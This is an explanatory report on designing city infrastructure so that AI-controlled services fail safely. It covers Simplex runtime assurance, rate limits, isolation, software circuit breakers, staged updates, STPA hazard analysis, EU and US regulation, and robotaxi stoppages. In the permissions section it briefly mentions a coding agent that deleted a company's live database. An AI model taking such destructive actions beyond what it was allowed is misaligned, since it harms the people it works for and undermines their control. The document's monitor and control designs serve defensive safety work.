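Engineers can design equipment to limit the damage from a failure automatically in several ways, each of which interrupts a cascade at a different point. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from aviation, power grids and cloud computing, and very little comes from city services.

| Practice | What it stops | Main cost | Where the best evidence comes from |
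|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | A dangerous command reaching equipment | The AI gets less room to work in | Aircraft |
| Limits on authority and speed | A wrong decision growing before anyone notices | A slower response to real emergencies | Expert advice, few measurements |
| Safe states for the whole city | Stopped devices blocking other services | More design work and equipment | Mostly untested |
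| Local operation | A lost data link stopping a service | Local equipment and weaker coordination | Simulated power grids |
| Separation and islands | Intruders and overloads moving between networks | No help from neighbours | Power grids |
| Circuit breakers in software | A runaway process | False alarms that stop useful work | Cloud systems |
| Staged updates | One bad update reaching everyone | Slower security fixes | Cloud systems |
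| Backups of a different design | One fault disabling both systems | Two systems to maintain | Cloud systems |
| Load shedding | An overload that keeps growing | Some people go without | Power grids |

### A simple controller that can take over

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will behave safely in every situation. Runtime assurance makes that proof unnecessary by limiting what the network can do. The best-known version is Simplex, a design pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how its three parts work together:

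1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, does the normal work. It performs well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
2. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it.
3. A monitor applies a switching rule that determines which controller is in charge.

In a Simplex design, engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this work gets no harder as the complex controller grows and doesn't have to be repeated when that controller changes. That suits AI, which suppliers update often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing, because tests never cover everything that happens in the open world.

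The F-16 fighter has a runtime assurance system, in which the pilot is the "complex controller", that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up just as the instructor was radioing for the third time. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

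The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The switching rule therefore has to allow for the time the simple controller needs to make the system safe.

Suppose an AI controller times the signals at a junction near a hospital. The ambulance entrance is 240 metres back from the stop line, so about 40 cars can queue before they block it. At most 15 cars a minute join the queue. The simple controller is a fixed plan with a long green for this road. After the queue reaches the limit, it can keep growing for about 70 seconds:

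- up to 10 seconds until the monitor takes its next reading
- 20 seconds to end the green on the other road safely
- about 40 seconds until movement at the front of the queue reaches the cars at the back

In 70 seconds, 17.5 more cars can arrive, so the limit is

40 − 15 × (70/60) = 22.5

and the monitor has to switch at 22 cars. If it waited until 35, the queue would reach about 57 before it began to clear, because movement takes longer to reach the back of a longer queue.

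This early switch leaves the AI controller with little more than half of the road's queuing space. On a road where 25 cars normally wait in the rush hour, the monitor would take over every day. Simplex always has this limitation, because the complex controller can only work where the simple one is certain to recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce the limitation in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving the monitor several simple controllers to choose from. Their system stayed safe in path-following tests with deliberate faults. A city could similarly keep separate fixed plans for the morning and evening.

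Designers also have to decide when to return control to the AI controller. If it took over again as soon as the queue fell to 21 cars, control could switch back and forth every few minutes. A "latched" system avoids this by keeping the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a queue of fewer than ten cars.

The monitor also needs its own sensor. If it shared a camera with the AI controller and that camera wrongly showed an empty road, both would be misled. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), safety standards generally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified machine-learning output.

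The aviation record is strong evidence for the principle but only weak evidence for applying it to traffic signals. The obvious escape for an aircraft about to hit the ground is to pull up, which rarely endangers anyone else. At a junction, giving the hospital road more green time keeps another road on red for longer, and that road may have an ambulance on it. The closest equivalent cities already have is the conflict monitor in the signal cabinet, which checks the colours of the lights but not the queues.

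International standards so far offer little detailed help. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. A series of technical specifications will succeed it. Part 3 of that series, which contains worked applications, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

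### Limits on what AI may change, and how fast

Operators can also restrict an AI system's commands in advance. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries published advice for operators of critical infrastructure, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The advice applies to traffic signals because the agencies count systems that automate vehicle flow as operational technology.

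The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also recommend contracts that let the operator switch off AI features. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies present no measurements of how well it works.

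One of their recommendations is that operators should push data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. This suits advisory AI much better than AI controllers. A forecasting model can work this way, and an attacker who takes it over still can't reach the equipment through it. A signal controller needs an inward link to send commands, so the operator has to restrict what can pass along that link.

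Limiting how fast an AI controller can change traffic signal timings gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also delays correct changes. Suppose the controller may move at most five seconds of green from one road to another in each 90-second cycle. A command to move 30 seconds would need six cycles, or nine minutes, to take full effect, whether it was a fault or a correct response to a crash. A city could shorten the delay for correct commands by letting an operator lift the limit, if an operator is free to do so.

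Permissions set a firmer limit. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database could not have done so without access to it, whatever its reasoning. Permissions are also easier to check than the model, because an engineer can list every action an account allows.

### Safe states for a whole city

A safe state that protects one device can be a poor choice when hundreds of devices enter it together, as happened when robotaxis stopped during the San Francisco blackout. Some runtime assurance systems have the same problem. In the system that Bansal and colleagues set out to improve, the safety layer detects obstacles that a car's AI has missed, but it can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop.

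Bansal and colleagues' new design adds a step before the safety layer stops the car. If the AI's plan would break a limit, the safety layer reports which one and requests another plan. It stops the car only if the second plan also fails the check. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee, provided that the checks are sound and the safety layer always has a safe action available. The added step could prevent some unnecessary stops, but it would not have prevented the long waits in San Francisco, where many cars had stopped to wait for a remote assistant.

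Traffic signals can fall back in steps as well. Suppose 30 cars a minute arrive at a junction that can handle 40 under AI control, 34 with stored fixed timings and 20 on flashing red. If the AI fails and the junction switches to fixed timings, no lasting queue forms, but if it goes straight to flashing red, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. Flashing red should therefore be reserved for faults that make the lights themselves unsafe.

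After its outages, Cloudflare adopted a similar sequence for its software, which it describes in *Code Orange*. If a program can't read new data, it keeps using the last good version ("fail stale"). If there is no good version, it either lets network traffic through without the failed function ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"), depending on which does less harm.

Those choices do not suit every city service. Traffic signals can usually run on yesterday's timings, but a hospital's risk score should disappear from the screen when its data are out of date, because yesterday's blood tests may not be good enough for today. Electronic ward doors may need to unlock when they fail so that staff can reach patients, while a drug cabinet should probably stay locked and have a key.

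A city planning safe states has to consider how many devices could enter them at once, and where. It might, for example, designate ambulance routes on which robotaxis must not stop in a live lane. The cars would need to store those routes onboard, since they may have lost their connection, and they would need enough space to pull over. No city has yet shown that such a rule works in a large emergency.

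### Working without the network

A service that can run on local equipment does not depend on a distant computer. In Korkali's simulations of the Polish grid, communication links strengthened the grid when it could run locally and weakened it when it could not. Running locally requires on-site hardware and staff who can operate it, and the service loses any coordination that needs the wider network.

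In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate says it wants operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months and still provide critical services. In the United States, CISA asks operators to plan for weeks or months of isolation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

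Minor shared services can defeat such a plan. A follow-up guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), lists several that control systems often borrow from office networks, including logins, backups, storage, network address lookup and clock time. Faults in the last two have already caused large outages. A blank address record started Amazon's in October 2025, and a server with the wrong date started Telstra's in July 2026.

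A run of green lights depends on neighbouring junctions having synchronised clocks. If each cabinet's clock drifts by up to one second a day when it loses the network, two neighbouring junctions could be 28 seconds out of step after two weeks, enough for cars released by the first to arrive on red at the second. After three months, they could be three minutes out of step. Every junction would still be safe and pass its local tests, but traffic would keep stopping. A satellite receiver in each cabinet would prevent the drift as long as satellite signals were available.

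An AI controller in the cloud is unavailable during isolation, so the fallback has to run the service for as long as the isolation lasts, including through rush hours and storms. Fixed traffic-signal timings that are acceptable for an afternoon may cause serious congestion over several weeks.

### Separation, isolation and grid islands

The directorate considers networks physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches or computers. It defines isolation as the ability to disconnect a system and keep running it. Operators need separation first, because a control system that shares a switch with the payroll office stops working when somebody unplugs that switch.

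Disconnecting everything at once is disruptive, so the guide gives an example of a graduated plan for an imaginary electricity company:

1. Remote workers lose access to the control systems.
2. Staff on the premises lose remote access to them too.
3. The company cuts all links between control systems and other networks.
4. It cuts less important links to the control systems of other operators.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

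The company decides in advance what will trigger each step of disconnection, and it cuts its most useful links to other operators last. Saint Paul, by contrast, shut down everything at once in 2025. If dispatch had run on separate equipment, the city might have been able to disconnect its offices while keeping its vehicles linked to the dispatch software.

Even when isolation works, staff have to do by hand what connected systems did automatically, and the operator loses data from other utilities. After its attack in 2026, Suisun City kept answering emergencies by passing calls to its neighbours, which an isolated dispatch centre might be unable to do. A plan should therefore specify which links to keep for mutual help, and provide another way to communicate once those links are gone.

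Full physical isolation is often impossible for equipment spread across a city, because its data travel over a phone company's lines. The directorate advises operators to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything that crosses them. Encryption can keep an attacker from reading or altering a command, but it doesn't help when the phone network fails, so the equipment still needs a local fallback.

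Power grids apply the same idea through islands, areas that can disconnect from the main grid and supply themselves. During the blackout of April 2025, protective equipment disconnected the power lines from Spain to France and Morocco within seconds, and the collapse remained almost entirely within Spain and Portugal. But the disconnection also cut the peninsula off from the support of neighbouring grids, and operators later used the connections to help restart the Spanish grid.

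A part of the city grid that disconnects and runs as an island has to balance supply and demand almost immediately. Suppose a district uses 40 megawatts and has local generators and batteries that can supply 15. When it disconnects, it has to drop 25 megawatts of demand within seconds or it will lose power as well. If the hospital, dispatch centre and water pumps together need 9 megawatts, 6 are left for everyone else.

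Such an island protects the hospital if the main grid fails, but it cuts off most of its own district needlessly if the grid is only briefly unstable. Engineers can reduce these false separations by waiting for clearer signs of trouble, though a cascade as fast as Spain's leaves little time to wait.

### Circuit breakers in software

Just as an electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when it gets too high, a software circuit breaker stops a process that produces too many errors or makes too many changes in a short time. It limits the damage without having to identify the cause.

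A Cloudflare failure on 20 February 2026 (no known AI role) shows how useful a breaker can be. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that a new automated task was supposed to remove customers' internet addresses that were waiting for deletion. Because of a small mistake in its request, the task received the full list of customers' address blocks and began to delete them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it, and some customers' services became unreachable.

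Because the task worked through the list gradually, the engineer could stop it before it withdrew the other three-quarters of the blocks. At an average of 22 blocks a minute, withdrawing all of them would have taken more than three hours. A breaker that paused the task after 1 per cent of the blocks, or 43, would have stopped it in about two minutes. Repair took much longer than the damage, and the last blocks came back more than four hours after the engineer had stopped the task. Cloudflare now plans a breaker for changes that are too fast or too broad.

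A badly tuned breaker can make a cascade worse, much as the data centres' backup systems disturbed the grid in Virginia in July 2024. Engineers need to vary the thresholds or timing of breakers that respond to the same event, so that they don't all trip together.

A software circuit breaker could pause an AI dispatcher that reassigned 30 ambulances in a minute when it normally reassigns two. But a major accident might justify 30 reassignments, so pausing new changes is safer than cancelling existing ones. A human dispatcher also needs to be able to restart the system quickly.

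### Errors that spread among AI agents

Companies increasingly connect AI agents so that one works on another's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent typically accepts a flawed result from another agent without the rough check a human colleague might make. Researchers have begun to test ways of containing such errors, but so far on office-style tasks rather than city services.

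Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false statement much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let β be the chance that the statement passes from one agent to a reader in one round of messages, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a round. If every agent reads the same number of others, k, a rare error starts to spread when

βk > δ

If each agent reads three others and β is 0.1, the error spreads unless agents drop it at least 30 per cent of the time. If each agent reads only one other, they need to drop it only 10 per cent of the time. A designer can therefore slow an error by improving the checks or removing links between agents.

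In the researchers' experiments, agents hardly ever corrected themselves. The fitted values of δ were 0.025 or lower, while β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. In the fitted models, a single planted error eventually took hold in 82 to 100 per cent of the agents, depending on how they were connected.

Evidence is mixed on which layout is safest. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, cites work in which decentralised groups absorbed errors before they could spread. In Xie's experiments, errors spread more slowly in a decentralised group but still reached about 98 per cent of it, so the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to intervene.

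Xie and colleagues also built a layer that tracks where each statement came from and intervenes in the messages between agents. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. That is a large improvement for agents writing a report, but it would not be enough for agents that control equipment, because up to one planted error in nine would still get through.

In *OrchestraBench* (2026), an AI model that supervised seven-step chains of work cut the spread of an error by a factor of about 5.5. But the researchers had given it the correct value from the earlier step, and they attribute most of the improvement to that value rather than to the model's own ability to detect mistakes. This suggests that cities should spend money on an independent measurement, such as a second traffic sensor, before adding another AI model to check the first.

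*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that checks each change an agent wants to make to a cloud system just before the change takes effect. The agent can never make a change without the gate's approval, but the gate's assessment is probabilistic and can be wrong.

### Staged updates and urgent fixes

A staged update, unlike CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, goes to a small group of systems first. The supplier checks that those systems are healthy before continuing, and restores the previous version (a rollback) if something goes wrong.

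Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, as it does with software. In one of its systems, customers who use the free service get each change first, and updates reach the most critical customers more slowly. Staged updates can still be frequent, as the company started more than 50 deployments of that system in seven days. Cloudflare says that the change behind its November 2025 outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the failure. No similar failure has yet tested this claim in public.

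Suppose a city updates the software at its 300 junctions in four hourly waves, bringing the total to 3, then 30, 120 and 300. A fault that appears within an hour disturbs three junctions instead of 300. But if the update fixes a security flaw, the last 180 junctions stay exposed for another three hours. That delay matters more now that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws faster.

A Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025, in which AI had no known role, shows what can happen when engineers hurry. The company was rolling out, in stages, protection against a serious flaw in widely used web software. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a different system, which reached every server within seconds. This triggered an old programming error. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's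 traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

The engineers had used an emergency switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly. It had worked before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule. All three Cloudflare outages described here began with work meant to improve security or reliability. That work included the permission change in November and the deletion task in February, which belonged to the programme that introduced staged changes. Safety work also changes live systems, so it needs the same precautions as any other update.

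Staging also misses faults that take a long time to appear. The defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had been running worldwide for more than three months. A city that starts with quiet suburban junctions will also have trouble catching faults that appear only in heavy traffic. It could include one busy junction in the first wave and station an engineer there, ready to restore the old software.

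### Backups of a different design

A backup should work differently from the main system, because a fault they share can disable both. Cloudflare tested this unintentionally in late 2025, when it was running two generations of its traffic software with different designs. The newer one crashed in November while the older one kept running, and in December the older one failed while the newer one kept working.

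The older software also reduced errors during the November outage, when engineers switched two important services to it at 13:05, almost an hour and a half before the main repair. Cloudflare says the older version had the same problem but was less affected by it, so the backup was useful despite its fault.

Running two designs side by side limits how many hospitals a single failure affects, but unlike keeping one as a backup, it doesn't reduce the number of failures at each hospital. If half of a city's hospitals use one system and half use another, and each system fails once a year, the average hospital still has one failure a year. But the city has two failures that each affect half its hospitals, instead of one that affects them all and leaves ambulances with nowhere to divert.

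Both arrangements require paying for two systems and training staff to use them. The older or simpler one also tends to get less attention over time. Cloudflare is moving its customers to the newer software, which makes maintenance easier but removes the accidental protection it had in December.

### Dropping the least important work

Refusing part of the incoming work can shrink any queue that grows during a cascade. Power grids do this automatically. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and protective equipment disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand match again. This load shedding is meant to prevent a complete blackout.

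Load shedding helps against only some kinds of fault. During the 2025 blackout, it started automatically in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, because the voltage was already too high and cutting demand tends to raise it further.

Operators also have to know what the customers they disconnect do. In Texas in 2021, deliberate power cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to identify their critical customers first and to set a target for each, such as a number of megawatts or gallons of water a day. The list soon becomes outdated if nobody checks it, because a new data centre or pumping station can change which customers matter most.

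Online services often face the same overload during recovery. After Cloudflare repaired its network in November 2025, so many customers tried and retried to log in that the control panel was disrupted for another 50 minutes. The company solved this by adding capacity. An emergency call centre usually can't add capacity quickly, so it needs a rule for what to postpone.

Take the call centre from the earlier example, with 8.4 calls a minute arriving and only 17 people free to answer. At 2.5 minutes each, the calls would keep 21 people busy. Suppose call-takers spend the first half-minute finding out whether a call is urgent, and promise to ring back the quarter of callers who can wait. The work then falls to

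8.4 × 0.5 + 6.3 × 2 = 16.8

so 17 people can just keep up. An hour of this leaves 126 people waiting to be rung back. When calls return to six a minute and all 20 call-takers are free again, they need about 50 minutes to ring everyone. But if one postponed call in a hundred is really an emergency, the centre will delay help to about one person in serious danger for every hour that the rule is in force.

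## Testing for cascades and the legal duties of operators

A fallback helps only against failures that its designers foresaw. Operators often discover a dependency when it fails, but mapping, hazard analysis and testing can reveal many dependencies earlier. European law is starting to require some of this work, while American law requires much less.

### Mapping what each service needs

A dependency map starts as a list. For each service, staff record what it needs, who supplies it and how long the service can run without it. They then put the same questions to the suppliers, because the most dangerous links may be one or two steps away. A map for an imaginary dispatch centre might include these entries:

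| Need | Main source | Backup | What the suppliers' answers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone lines | Company A | Company B | Both companies' cables run through one exchange |
| Electricity | The grid | A generator with fuel for 24 hours | The fuel depot's pumps run on grid electricity |
| Sorting calls by urgency | An AI tool | A neighbouring centre | The neighbour's tool uses the same AI model |

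Engineers then look for the smallest set of failures that would stop each service. The loss of the exchange alone would stop the telephone lines, even though two companies supply them.

Such a map misses links that nobody thinks to record, like the link between a hospital's full car park and the traffic outside. It also goes out of date whenever a supplier changes its own suppliers, so somebody has to keep asking suppliers for updates.

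### Hazard analysis of control loops

A service can also cause harm while every part of it works, as London's dispatch software did in 1992. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such cases. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out its four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the harm to prevent.
2. Draw the control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
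3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could lead to those circumstances.

In the third step, analysts check four possibilities for every command, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies to advanced AI. For an AI dispatch tool that assigns ambulances, they might find the following:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
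|---|---|
| Missing | The tool mistakes a new emergency for a known one and sends nobody |
| Given when it should not be | The tool assigns an ambulance that is already treating a patient |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The tool holds a call while it waits for a nearer ambulance |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The tool cancels one ambulance before another has accepted the call |

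In the second case, a crew reports that it is free, then stops to treat someone in the street, and the network loses the message about the new patient. The tool issues an unsafe command because it treats the old status as current. A requirement to prevent this could read, "The tool must not assign an ambulance whose status is more than 60 seconds old until a dispatcher has confirmed by radio that it is free." Engineers can test this by cutting the data link to one ambulance and checking whether the tool prompts the dispatcher for confirmation.

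The requirement creates a new problem if the whole network fails. With 60 ambulances and 20 seconds per radio call, one dispatcher would need 20 minutes to check the fleet, and the first answers would be out of date well before the last call. Analysts therefore have to repeat the analysis with the requirement in place. They might then add a rule that crews report by radio whenever their status changes during an outage.

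*From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that the third step of STPA needed little modification for AI systems. The most common type of unsafe command it identified came from a malfunctioning controller, but others came from poor design decisions, misuse or poor coordination between teams. STPA does not estimate how likely each case is, and its third step ignores existing safeguards, so it can produce a long list that engineers still have to rank.

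### Simulations, deliberate faults and exercises

Engineers can use a digital copy of a city, often called a digital twin, to test failures that would be too dangerous to cause in reality, but they still have to choose which ones to test. In the Polish grid model described earlier, only 540 of about 4.2 million pairs of components were dangerous. Testing 1,000 pairs at random would give about a 12 per cent chance of finding at least one. Dangerous pairs tended to be close together, so it makes sense to start with components that share a street, a cable duct or a flood zone.

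A simulation can reveal surprising consequences of known connections, but not connections that its builders left out. Engineers can look for those by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a small failure in the real system. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random. A city could disconnect the AI controller at one junction and check that stored timings take over, with an engineer present to end the test if queues get too long.

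Operators can safely start testing at a quiet junction at 3 am, but the test also has to work in the rush hour, when there is little spare capacity. Showing that a backup is reliable also takes many tests. A backup that starts correctly in 12 monthly tests could still have a failure rate as high as 22 per cent, because a backup with that rate would pass all 12 about one time in 20.

Exercises test people and organisations as well as equipment. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary emergency, while a live exercise uses real crews and vehicles. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, named Pam, flooding New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, with no known AI role in the disaster.

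The Pam scenario was broadly right about the flooding and the displacement of more than a million people, but much less accurate about how people would behave. It assumed that only about a third of residents would leave beforehand, but most did, and it predicted more than 60,000 deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000. Planners had recognised that many residents had no car but had not finished planning transport for them when Katrina arrived, so identifying a problem in an exercise does not ensure that it is solved in time. One match between a scenario and a disaster is also weak evidence of how well city simulations predict in general, and models of power grids still reproduce only some of the ways real blackouts spread.

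A joint exercise among a city's utilities, hospitals, dispatchers and AI companies should be large enough to overload something. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts before they failed in December 2025. A useful exercise might have several dispatchers call Waymo's hotline at once while hundreds of simulated cars send help requests to its remote assistants.

### What EU law requires

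The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI. This category includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritize emergency crews, or triage emergency patients. It also includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

These duties do not apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The amendments became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties, as the law firm Cooley explains:

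| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for infrastructure and emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. In the original Act, that date was a final deadline for systems already in service. A city would therefore probably have to make a newly bought dispatch tool comply sooner, but it could run an old one for years without meeting the requirements.

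The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A traffic signal controller could fit both descriptions, since its purpose is to shorten queues but a fault could trap an ambulance in traffic.

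The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI that adjusts traffic lights in real time as a safety component, and note that a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. Software that analyses traffic without triggering changes itself does not count as one. The Commission published the draft in May, before the definition changed, so the final version may differ.

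Under the draft, infrastructure AI is high-risk only if the government has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The same signal software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. Emergency-call systems can be high-risk without meeting this condition.

The draft sorts emergency and hospital tools as follows:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Ranking waiting calls by urgency, even if a person decides what to do | Transcribing calls and picking out keywords |
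| Recommending where to send crews during a wildfire | General forecasts of floods or fires |
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Estimating recovery times to manage beds |

Under the draft, a tool is not exempt just because a person stays in charge, which is sensible because people readily accept automated advice. But the draft focuses on direct harm, so it leaves out some likely starting points for a cascade. For example, an inaccurate bed forecast can lead to a full emergency department and ambulances being sent elsewhere. The draft also excludes AI that predicts the load on a communications network, although emergency calls may depend on that network.

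Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the main duties of operators of electricity, gas and water networks: to take suitable technical and organisational measures, have qualified staff supervise the AI, report serious incidents, and keep records. The list does not include joint testing with other operators.

The EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities comes closer to requiring a dependency map. Each critical organisation must assess its risks, including how much it depends on other sectors and they depend on it. The directive replaced rules that covered only energy and transport, according to DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026).

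The European Union's *CER directive* (2022) gave member governments until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical organisations. To qualify, an organisation must provide an essential service, and an incident there must threaten significant disruption. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Designation Letter* (2026) says organisations then have ten months to put risk assessments, protective measures and 24-hour incident reporting in place. An organisation identified on the last permitted day would have until about mid-May 2027.

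In May 2026, the Commission took Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden to court for not adopting the directive into national law, according to Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER*. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* records that the Dutch law took effect on 15 August. If the Commission keeps its draft interpretation, a delay in identifying critical organisations would also delay the AI Act's protection for their infrastructure.

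### Montana's law on AI that controls infrastructure

Montana has one of the few US state laws directly about AI that controls critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires whoever deploys such a system to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised national or international framework. A plan prepared under federal rules also satisfies the law.

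The operator has to write the policy "after deploying the system", so the AI may be running the equipment before anyone has written down its risks. The section does not require the operator to test a fallback, consult the services that depend on the equipment or publish anything.

The original bill required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The duty would have made operators keep a fallback, although a "reasonable" time could be anything from minutes to days unless regulators defined it for each service.

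### After the robotaxi stoppages

In February 2026, two months after Waymo's cars stalled in the blackout, SFMTA asked California's regulators to require every robotaxi company to:

- write an emergency plan that suits the size of its fleet and draws on its record in real emergencies
- consult the affected public agencies on the draft
- give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages if they ask
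- test the plan with those agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road
- update the plan as its fleet or service area grows

The city was considering events worse than a blackout, such as an earthquake that starts fires and destroys roads at the same time. Stalled cars could then block evacuation routes. SFMTA wants cooperation to be mandatory because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit.

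Waymo told the state utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. It said it had already made improvements, and cited a round-the-clock incident team and more than 100 specialists on call.

In April, the California Public Utilities Commission agreed to consider what extra qualifications, reporting and safety protocols driverless services need, according to a later commission document. A union had meanwhile filed a complaint asking the commission to fine Waymo and suspend its permit. The commission's *Proposed Decision* in the rule-making case includes a section on reporting and safety protocols for purpose-built driverless vehicles.

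SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed that a driverless car blocking a lane or an emergency route be moved within five minutes if it can drive, or within 30 if it needs staff or a tow truck. The 30-minute limit might not have helped the ambulance that a Waymo blocked during the blackout, because city staff made their second call 27 minutes after their first, still within the limit.

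Meanwhile, on 14 August, the commission approved Waymo service in the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already approved the same areas in 2025. If SFMTA is right about permits, the commission's approval reduced the city's leverage.

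The DMV acted much more strictly in November, when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, so the order was not a response to the blackout (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*). The company then paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

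The United States has no federal safety law for driverless vehicles. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is near San Francisco, announced a bill on how these vehicles should behave in emergencies. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* reports that the bill would require companies to provide response plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would let officials mark areas for the cars to avoid. The federal road safety agency would write national emergency standards. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how companies work with emergency crews.

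Mullin acknowledges that the bill offers public agencies no money for the extra training they would need. Requiring operators to run a hotline would also achieve little without a time limit for answering calls. Waymo already had a hotline during the blackout, and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call.

China reacted faster to the Wuhan stoppage. Within weeks it suspended new permits nationwide, which stopped companies from enlarging their fleets, starting tests or entering new cities, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). By late July, The Star reported that China had resumed issuing licences, with the cause of the stoppage still unpublished. A suspension keeps the risk from growing while investigators work, but other companies and cities can't learn from a fault unless its cause is published.

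### Who should see the stoppage data

Waymo released its stoppage totals for the blackout but still claims the right to keep such figures confidential in future reports. The company objects that the raw count is a poor measure of its effect on traffic. The concern is reasonable, since some public accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars that stopped. Publishing detailed locations could also reveal passengers' journeys or show competitors where a company does most of its business.

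SFMTA argues that stoppages on public roads are a public matter, and that emergency planners need to know where they happen and how long they last. If a company and a city reviewed the records together, they might find, for example, that cars often stall near a robotaxi depot close to a fire station. SFMTA also wants the commission to decide in advance which kinds of data are public, because ride-hailing companies have fought over similar questions for more than a decade. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a 2025 proposed decision found that those companies had not justified keeping most of their trip data secret.

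Waymo's objection to the raw count is a reason to release more detail. The 1,593 stops during the blackout add up to 53 hours of stationary cars if they averaged two minutes each, but 266 hours if they averaged ten. Only the durations would show which total is closer, and only the locations would show whether the cars were on ambulance routes or parked out of the way.

Regulators could protect passengers and trade secrets by giving exact records to emergency planners under confidentiality rules and publishing summaries for everyone else. The summaries would need to separate stops that blocked a lane from those that did not, and report how long the blockages lasted. Planners need the exact records soon after an emergency, because a fleet can grow considerably before the next one.
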